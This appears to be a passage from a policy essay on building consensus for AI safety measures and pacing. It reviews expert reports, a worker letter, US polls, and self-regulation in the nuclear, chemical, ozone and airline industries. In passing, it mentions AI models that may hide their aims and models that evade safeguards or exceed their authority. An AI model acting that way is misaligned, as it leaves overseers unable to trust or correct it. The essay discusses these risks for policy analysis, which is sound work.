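Lawmakers' opinions are harder to find. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of American policymakers, a survey of 690 local officials about technologies such as self-driving cars and robotic surgery. Bills and votes are still better evidence of what legislators will accept. The most prominent evidence since 2023 of what company staff think is a signed letter, not a survey.

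### An assessment, a research agenda and a letter

Scientists and company employees have also tried to turn individual opinions into a joint position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does this by reviewing the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it could cause and how well safeguards work. Its writers, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, don't recommend policies. They can describe a disagreement without resolving it because nobody has to approve a rule at the end.

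Governments can easily support the report because backing it doesn't commit them to using the findings in any particular way. Even so, the number of governments backing it fell from 33 for the 2025 edition to 29 for the 2026 edition, according to two documents from a separate project in Singapore that drew on the report. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that scientists agree less, since governments may have had diplomatic reasons to withdraw.

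*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended as individuals, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and researchers from leading Chinese institutions. A committee of eight had circulated a draft, and the organisers revised it over several rounds of comments until it stated what they considered points of broad agreement.

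The drafters avoided the hardest disputes by leaving out policy. They focused on "areas of mutual interest", work that developers can share without helping their rivals much, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aircraft safety. A list of research topics doesn't require anyone to stop doing anything, so people who disagree about pausing or open models can both endorse it. The drafters could recommend research on risk thresholds, for example, without stating how much risk is too much.

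A second meeting in May 2026 drew participants from 13 countries and led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It gave more prominence to preparing society for AI failures and misuse, because efforts to prevent them had gaps. A companion report set out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

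The 2026 writers welcomed the high level of agreement among experts, but wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them. Agreement about research had therefore not been enough to make developers use those methods.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing AI development. According to The AI Daily Brief, they signed as individuals, not for their companies, and could give their own reasons in personal comments included in the published statement.

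A signed letter is poor evidence of what a workforce thinks. It doesn't record colleagues who disagreed, or who agreed but feared for their careers, so the signatures cannot show what share of staff want to slow down. The signatories also asked only for the tools to slow down, without saying how much, when, or on whose orders. Some safety advocates felt vindicated, while others thought the letter too mild.

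The letter came as company leaders were moving in the same direction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said that week he had discussed the "need" to slow down, and Amodei published his essay on pacing in September. We can't tell how much the letter influenced either of them.

The Trump administration was unconvinced. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the Treasury responded to calls for a slowdown by saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but the signatories had asked for an international effort. If that effort produced reliable ways to check what each country was doing, neither the United States nor China would have to simply trust that the other was holding back.

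### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

People can support a measure without agreeing on why it is right. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term they borrow from constitutional law. They recommend it when a problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose supporters could accept a list of rights without sharing a philosophy.

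They wanted to bring together researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about far more powerful AI in the future. Both groups might support rules against AI-generated disinformation, for instance. Companies, legislators and campaigners could cooperate in the same way.

Third-party audits suit this approach fairly well, because groups can support them without agreeing on why. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had contributors from AI safety groups, universities, an AI insurance company, a product-testing company and a right-leaning think tank. Their reasons for wanting audits could easily differ. An insurer needs audits to set its prices, a safety group wants to find dangers, and somebody who distrusts large government agencies may prefer private auditors. A developer may want a good report to show to customers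 and courts.

Those reasons start to matter when someone decides what the auditor should do. An insurer might be satisfied with a confidential estimate of losses, a campaigner would want the findings published, a developer seeking legal protection might prefer a compliance review, and someone worried about catastrophe would want the safety plan itself examined.

Stix and Maas warn that parties may agree only on a vague principle, such as responsible development, and so appear to agree without having a policy. They advise tying the agreement to something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. A bill that specifies how often auditors must visit and which records they may see would meet this standard, but the White House Accord would not, because its audits are unspecified.

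Pacing is harder to agree on when parties support it for different reasons, because the reason for slowing down determines when the slowdown should end. In this invented example, four parties agree to limit the development of more capable models, but for different reasons.

| Why the party wants to slow down | When it would want to speed up |
|---|---|
| Criminals could use new models to break into computers | When software makers have repaired the weaknesses that the models can find |
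| Nobody can tell whether a model is hiding its aims | When researchers have a reliable test |
| AI is replacing workers too quickly | When those workers have new jobs or government support |
| Its rivals have agreed to slow down too | As soon as a rival speeds up |

If software makers finished their repairs in six months, the party worried about break-ins would start training again. The party waiting for a test for hidden aims would think the first party had broken its promise, and the party that had slowed down only because its rivals did would speed up at once. The agreement could collapse even though everyone had acted in good faith. Stix and Maas call such agreements brittle for this reason and treat them as a stopgap until the parties have discussed their differences properly.

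Even people who worry about AI disagree about when to stop developing it. *Polls on de accelerating AI* reports a poll on a forum for effective altruists, who often worry about AI risk. In it, 26% wanted some kind of pause immediately, 21% wanted one only after a particular event or threshold, 13% never wanted anyone to build AGI, and 31% preferred some other regulation. Only 39 people voted, and they chose to take part, so the percentages can't be generalized to a wider group.

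*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking American and Chinese experts which risks they see and which remedies they find most promising. The paper concedes that their answers would probably conflict at first, but suggests they might also reveal unexpected common ground, and that dialogue between experts could speed up agreement.

The paper also recommends that developers work out what would be enough to justify continuing. Their existing policies mostly state necessary conditions. A company may promise not to release a model unless it passes a test, but that doesn't commit anyone to accepting a model that passes as safe. To end a limit on development, the parties need a sufficient condition, a list of steps that everyone accepts as enough to justify going on once they are done. Without one, they are in much the same position as the players in the shared-loss experiments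 who did not know the threshold.

A fixed delay, such as the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed, needs less agreement because it would end on a known date, whatever each party's reasons for accepting it. But the danger might still be there when the delay ended.

### Who is missing from the consensus

A consensus can look broader than it is if nobody asks the people who disagree. A conference on AI safety mostly attracts people who think the subject is important, and a document that includes only points of broad agreement does not show how many participants rejected the points it left out.

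Experts disagree enormously about the most extreme risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks it is effectively zero. Many AI experts in the paper's survey knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, and those who knew least were the least worried.

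The survey doesn't establish whether ignorance of the subject causes scepticism. Reading more might make these sceptics worry more, but people who find the danger implausible also have less reason to read about it. The paper argues that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, so it is not a neutral source on what sceptics believe.

A sceptic about extinction risk could still support many safety measures. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also deals with child sexual abuse images, harm to vulnerable chatbot users and attacks on computer networks, all of which are already problems. A company that dismisses extinction risk may still want to prevent the theft of its models. Organisers who invite only people worried about extinction could miss sceptics' support, and could be surprised by the opposition when a legislator turns their consensus into a bill.

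One remedy is to look for disagreement from the start. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds, with 29 European AI experts in mid-2024. The researchers used the first round to find the issues that most divided the experts. Few of the experts came from industry, so the results are weak evidence of what companies would accept. But the organisers of a joint statement could use the same method and publish how many people rejected each point and why. They could do this without giving dissenters a veto, which could make the text too vague to be useful.

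### What the American public supports

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought it was too fast. About 80% of adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

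In a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73% saw a high risk that AI would break into secure computer systems, 65% a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction, as The Pulse of NH reports in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Because people worry about different risks, those who want AI to slow down could disagree about when it should speed up again, like the parties in the pacing example.

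In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans preferred to slow AI down rather than stop it, but that most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The United States could do both if China slowed down too. But in May, Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reported that voters were split on AI regulation, with 51% in favour of working with other countries and 49% preferring the United States to act alone.

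Survey questions about particular rules are better evidence of what people would accept than questions about their worries. In June the polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults for *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Eighty-nine per cent agreed that AI companies should have to let independent third parties review their most powerful models, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety tests. Support was almost equal among Democrats and Republicans.

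That month the AI Policy Institute, which argues for regulation, found in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute also sensibly checked whether the wording affected voters' preferences, since a safety measure sounds more attractive when the question leaves out its drawbacks. Someone who supports outside reviews might be less keen if the reviews delayed a useful product by six months.

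People also disagreed about who should regulate AI. In a December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Legislators can therefore cite strong public support for outside reviews, but not for any particular regulator.

On election day in November 2026, voters in 43 cities chose to restrict the building of data centres, according to NDTV Profit. They were voting on a rule, not answering a poll. But the rule covered only local construction, so a developer could still train the same model elsewhere.

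## How other industries came to accept safety rules

Public alarm has pushed other industries to accept safety rules and sometimes to write their own, as American nuclear operators and chemical makers did after frightening accidents. The largest producer of ozone-destroying chemicals came to support a treaty against them, and airlines agreed to pool reports of their mistakes. Unlike laboratory games, these cases show how companies behaved over years with large sums at stake, but each case had several causes.

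### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 threatened every American nuclear operator, including those that had done nothing wrong. By the end of the year, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is a history of INPO based on more than a hundred interviews. The title describes the operators' position, since another bad accident at any plant could have put them all out of business.

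INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers on loan from other operators, who can recognize a badly run control room. It watches the staff at work, interviews them and rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps the rating from the public, which makes staff more willing to be frank. But the heads of the other operators learn the rating at a closed meeting, so an executive with a poor plant has to face the people whose businesses that plant endangers.

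A poor rating can also cost money. The operators insure their plants through a company they own together, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Trout wants AI developers to have a similar insurer.

Unlike INPO, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) quotes Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and reports that INPO twice showed the NRC its private assessment of an operator. The NRC then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

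Congress's audit office, GAO (1991), found no evidence that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relied on evaluations by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) instead of its own inspections. But the NRC sometimes issued no safety notice because INPO had already warned plant operators, which could leave the public unaware of the problem.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer after 1980, and the United States has had no second accident as serious as Three Mile Island. Rees gives INPO much of the credit. But the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

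Peer inspection also missed some hazards. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking water had eaten through nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's head, leaving about a quarter of an inch. Lochbaum (2017) writes that a breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island. He blames managers who repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of cost and pressure to restart the reactor.

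INPO had an advantage that an AI version would lack. As King and Lenox point out, government regulation limited competition between nuclear operators. Most sold electricity in their own territory at regulated prices, so they lost no customers by teaching another operator how to run a plant.

### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In industry polls, most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Nash, who studied environmental codes in several industries, concludes that trade associations impose such codes only where the public already thinks the industry is unsafe or untrustworthy.

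In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

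King and Lenox tested whether the programme had made members cleaner. American factories must report the toxic chemicals they release to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those companies were members of the association at any one time after the programme began.

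The study weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of one with a 5,000-pound threshold. The study then estimated normal emissions for a plant of a given size and line of business, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate. It combined the scores of each company's plants and compared members with non-members.

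Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly. A stricter analysis, which in effect compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left, found no significant difference, but few companies joined or left, so the test was weak. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the program did harm, but are more confident that it did not make members improve faster than others.

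The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Its progress sped up after 1990, but that of Responsible Care's members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public pressure towards companies outside it. They also admit that members might have looked dirtier at first because they reported their emissions more carefully.

Later research found worse results for pollution but better ones for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Their companion paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different statistical method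 gave an effect less than a quarter as large, so the evidence that membership reduced accidents is stronger than the evidence for how much.

Both findings could be right. An explosion makes the news and damages the whole industry's reputation, while a small rise in pollution usually does neither. Companies that joined to protect their reputation would have had more reason to prevent explosions than to cut pollution. AI developers could likewise work hard on failures that embarrass them and neglect slower or less visible dangers.

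From 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required outside certification. The auditors mainly checked whether a company had a proper system for managing safety and pollution, not whether it had reached a particular level of emissions. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

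King was more hopeful in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He wrote that the industry had responded constructively to his study with new leadership, outside checks and a way to discipline members, and that these changes seemed to be helping. But the research he cited on emissions came out in 2005, when certification had barely begun. The later studies cover several years of certification, so they are better evidence about it.

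The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It does not compare members with non-members, so the programme may not have caused the fall. An outside audit can leave behaviour unchanged if the auditor looks only at procedures, and a compliance review of an AI developer's safety plan could have the same weakness.

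### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and propelled many aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from ultraviolet light. By the mid-1980s DuPont made roughly half of America's CFCs, according to MIT Technology Review. The company resisted further limits for years, but in September 1986 it announced that it would support international ones. Governments agreed to such limits in the Montreal Protocol a year later, and in March 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

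New science is one explanation for DuPont's change of position in 1986. The year before, British researchers had reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which alarmed the public. But when DuPont changed its position, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole.

Science probably mattered more in 1988, when DuPont reversed its position in three weeks, too short a time for its costs to have changed much. On 4 March its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was also thinning over the Northern Hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

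Profit better explains the earlier change. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that CFCs were becoming less profitable, and that international limits offered DuPont and a few other producers new and more profitable markets. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, partly because few customers would pay extra for them while CFCs were cheap and legal. A limit on CFCs would create customers for the substitutes. By DuPont's account, it spent $500 million on substitutes over the next few years.

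DuPont also had reason to fear American regulation. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, after many consumers had stopped buying them, and a lawsuit by an environmental group had put the EPA on a timetable to consider further limits. An American law would have restricted DuPont's American factories but not its foreign competitors, while a treaty would have restricted both. DuPont was in the same position as the company in the earlier worked example, which fights a rule that covers it alone and supports one that also covers its rivals.

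Maxwell and Briscoe treat DuPont's economic interests, the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation as joint causes. The timing suggests that DuPont came to support limits mainly because of profit and fear of regulation, and that science was the main reason those limits became a complete phase-out.

Governments also had an unusually easy choice. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein compares the Montreal Protocol on ozone with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which the United States never ratified. One set of estimates he uses put Montreal's benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion and its costs at $21 billion. The country would have gained more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country had complied. For Kyoto, another estimate put the costs to the United States at $325 billion and the benefits at $12 billion. On these figures, cutting CFCs was the best choice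 for the United States whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma over ozone.

Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, note that Britain did the opposite of the United States, accepting limits on CFCs slowly but supporting limits on greenhouse gases. A general liking for treaties therefore cannot explain either country's behaviour. Magraw (2008) objects that cost-benefit analysis cannot be meaningfully applied to climate change, and that Sunstein underestimates how many more activities a climate treaty has to change than an ozone treaty does. If he is right, the dollar figures for Kyoto mean little, but his second objection strengthens the case that ozone was the easier problem.

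### Why airlines share their mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks before and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national system for reporting safety incidents. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA began running the system instead. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before it shares what it has learned.

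Pilots also get limited protection from penalties. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally not impose a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it from another source.

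Since 2007 airlines have pooled data from flight recorders and staff reports through a joint programme with the FAA. An airline can see whether its planes approach a certain runway too fast more often than average, but it cannot look up a particular competitor's data.

Rival airlines cooperate on safety because a crash makes passengers nervous about flying with any of them. They also use the same airports and aircraft, so a hazard that one airline finds may threaten the others. A warning about a confusing runway sign won't help a competitor win passengers, but an AI company that reports a dangerous capability may show rivals what they could build.

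The industry and the FAA report that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% in the ten years from 1998. Data sharing was one cause, along with better aircraft and cockpit alarms. Shared data is useless if nobody acts on it. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators found records of planes and helicopters coming close to each other there more than 15,000 times in about three years.

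AI developers resemble aircraft manufacturers more than airlines, and manufacturers can hide things from pilots, who then cannot report them. Boeing did not tell pilots about a flight-control system on its 737 MAX that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Confidential reporting for AI would therefore have to include developers' engineers as well as customers. The reports would also have to go to a body that could not punish the engineers, just as pilots send theirs to NASA.

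### Regulating themselves to avoid a law

Companies may also adopt their own rules so that legislators don't impose stricter ones. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this mathematically. In their model, consumers can organise and campaign for a law, but doing so is expensive. If an industry restrains itself enough first, a law would add too little to justify the expense.

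As a made-up example, suppose a law would cut pollution by 100 tons, consumers value each ton cut at $1 million, and a successful campaign for the law would cost them $40 million. If the industry does nothing, consumers gain $60 million by campaigning. If the industry voluntarily cuts 61 tons, the law would cut only 39 more, worth $39 million. That is less than the campaign would cost, so consumers don't campaign. They gain $61 million instead of $60 million, and the industry avoids having to cut the last 39 tons.

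An industry restrains itself more when a law is easier to get. If campaigning for a law cost $90 million, the industry would need to cut only a little more than 10 tons to prevent it. If campaigning cost more than $100 million, the threat of a law would not be credible, and the industry would not need to cut anything. Anyone who wants better voluntary behaviour therefore has a reason to keep a law achievable.

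Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies reduced toxic releases more when the threat increased. This supports the theory, but places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who care more about pollution and could influence companies even without a threat of regulation. The evidence on voluntary programmes is mixed. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) cites one study that found large reductions from an EPA programme and another that argued the effect disappeared after allowing for changes over time.

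A voluntary programme can also weaken demand for a law that would do more. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek strict regulation, especially when every company in the industry took part. If people respond to AI in the same way, a vague accord could do more to prevent a law when every developer signs it than when a few refuse.

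The theory predicts that AI companies will promise more when a law looks more likely. In February 2026, two months after President Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Six companies signed the White House Accord that September, while Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act and after the summer's break-ins had alarmed the public. Both events fit the theory, though Anthropic said it dropped the pledge because of competition from less careful developers.

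### How closely AI resembles these industries

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Ozone | Airlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared reputation** | Very strong | Strong | Weaker, as the dispute was about one product | Strong |
| **Visible accidents** | Three Mile Island | Bhopal | None, but scientists measured the damage | Crashes |
| **Safer substitutes** | Better-run plants, which also shut down less | For some chemicals | Yes, with higher profits | Better procedures and equipment |
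| **Number of firms** | Dozens of operators | About 1,500, of which 130 to 160 joined | A few large producers | Dozens of airlines |
| **Outside enforcement** | NRC can close a plant | None behind the original codes | Treaty and national laws | FAA can ground an airline |
| **Speed of technical change** | Slow | Fairly slow | Slow enough for a gradual phase-out | Slow |

**Shared reputation.** As in nuclear power and chemicals, one AI developer's accident could bring regulation on all of them. Concern about their shared reputation led chemical companies to create Responsible Care, an environmental and safety program, but it did not make its members cleaner. The same concern may therefore persuade AI companies to join a safety program without making them change their practices.

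**Visible accidents.** The break-ins of 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some work, but they did far less harm than the Bhopal gas leak. AI failures are also easier to hide than plane crashes, so rules on reporting incidents matter more for AI.

AI differs most from the ozone case in its lack of substitutes. DuPont could replace CFCs with another chemical that cooled a refrigerator just as well. An AI developer has no safer product that does everything its most capable model does, because the skills used to find and repair software flaws can also be used to exploit them. Developers can sell safeguards and restrict dangerous uses, but limiting a model's capability takes away something customers want.

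Few companies train frontier models, which should make agreement easier. But unlike INPO's members, these companies compete fiercely, and some of the strongest are in China, where an American association couldn't bind them. DuPont had a similar problem with its foreign rivals, who were bound only by a treaty.

AI developers face more outside enforcement than chemical companies did under the original Responsible Care code, but much less than nuclear operators do. California and the European Union can fine them, and export controls have already forced Anthropic to take models offline. But no American agency licenses frontier models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. An AI version of INPO, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, would therefore have no comparable regulator to turn to when a member ignored it.

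AI changes faster than any of the four industries. INPO can visit a nuclear plant every two years because the reactor changes little between visits. A developer that trained a new frontier model every six months would produce four in that time. Embedded evaluators, such as METR's team at Anthropic, are better suited to this pace than periodic inspectors.

### The cases that rarely get told

INPO, the Montreal Protocol and aviation reporting are famous because they worked. Studying only such cases can lead people to mistake a common feature for a cause of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 industries try to regulate themselves and 4 succeed. In all 4, the companies share a reputation, but so do the companies in 12 of the 16 industries that fail. Only a quarter of the industries with a shared reputation would then have succeeded.

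Responsible Care is a useful example partly because researchers had enough data to discover that its results were disappointing. King and Lenox point out that few industries publish such detailed figures, and that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many others. It would be almost impossible in AI at present, because no public register records how often models evade their safeguards or exceed their authority. A voluntary AI programme could therefore fail for years before outsiders had evidence of it.

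An industry may not adopt a good safety model until it has had its own disaster. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which began with an explosion that killed 11 workers, a presidential commission's report suggested that offshore oil companies create a self-policing body. The Oil & Gas Journal pointed to INPO, the nuclear power industry's version, as an example. INPO had existed for three decades by then, but the oil industry took up the idea seriously only after the spill. BP, which owned the well, had considered itself committed to the highest safety standards before the accident.
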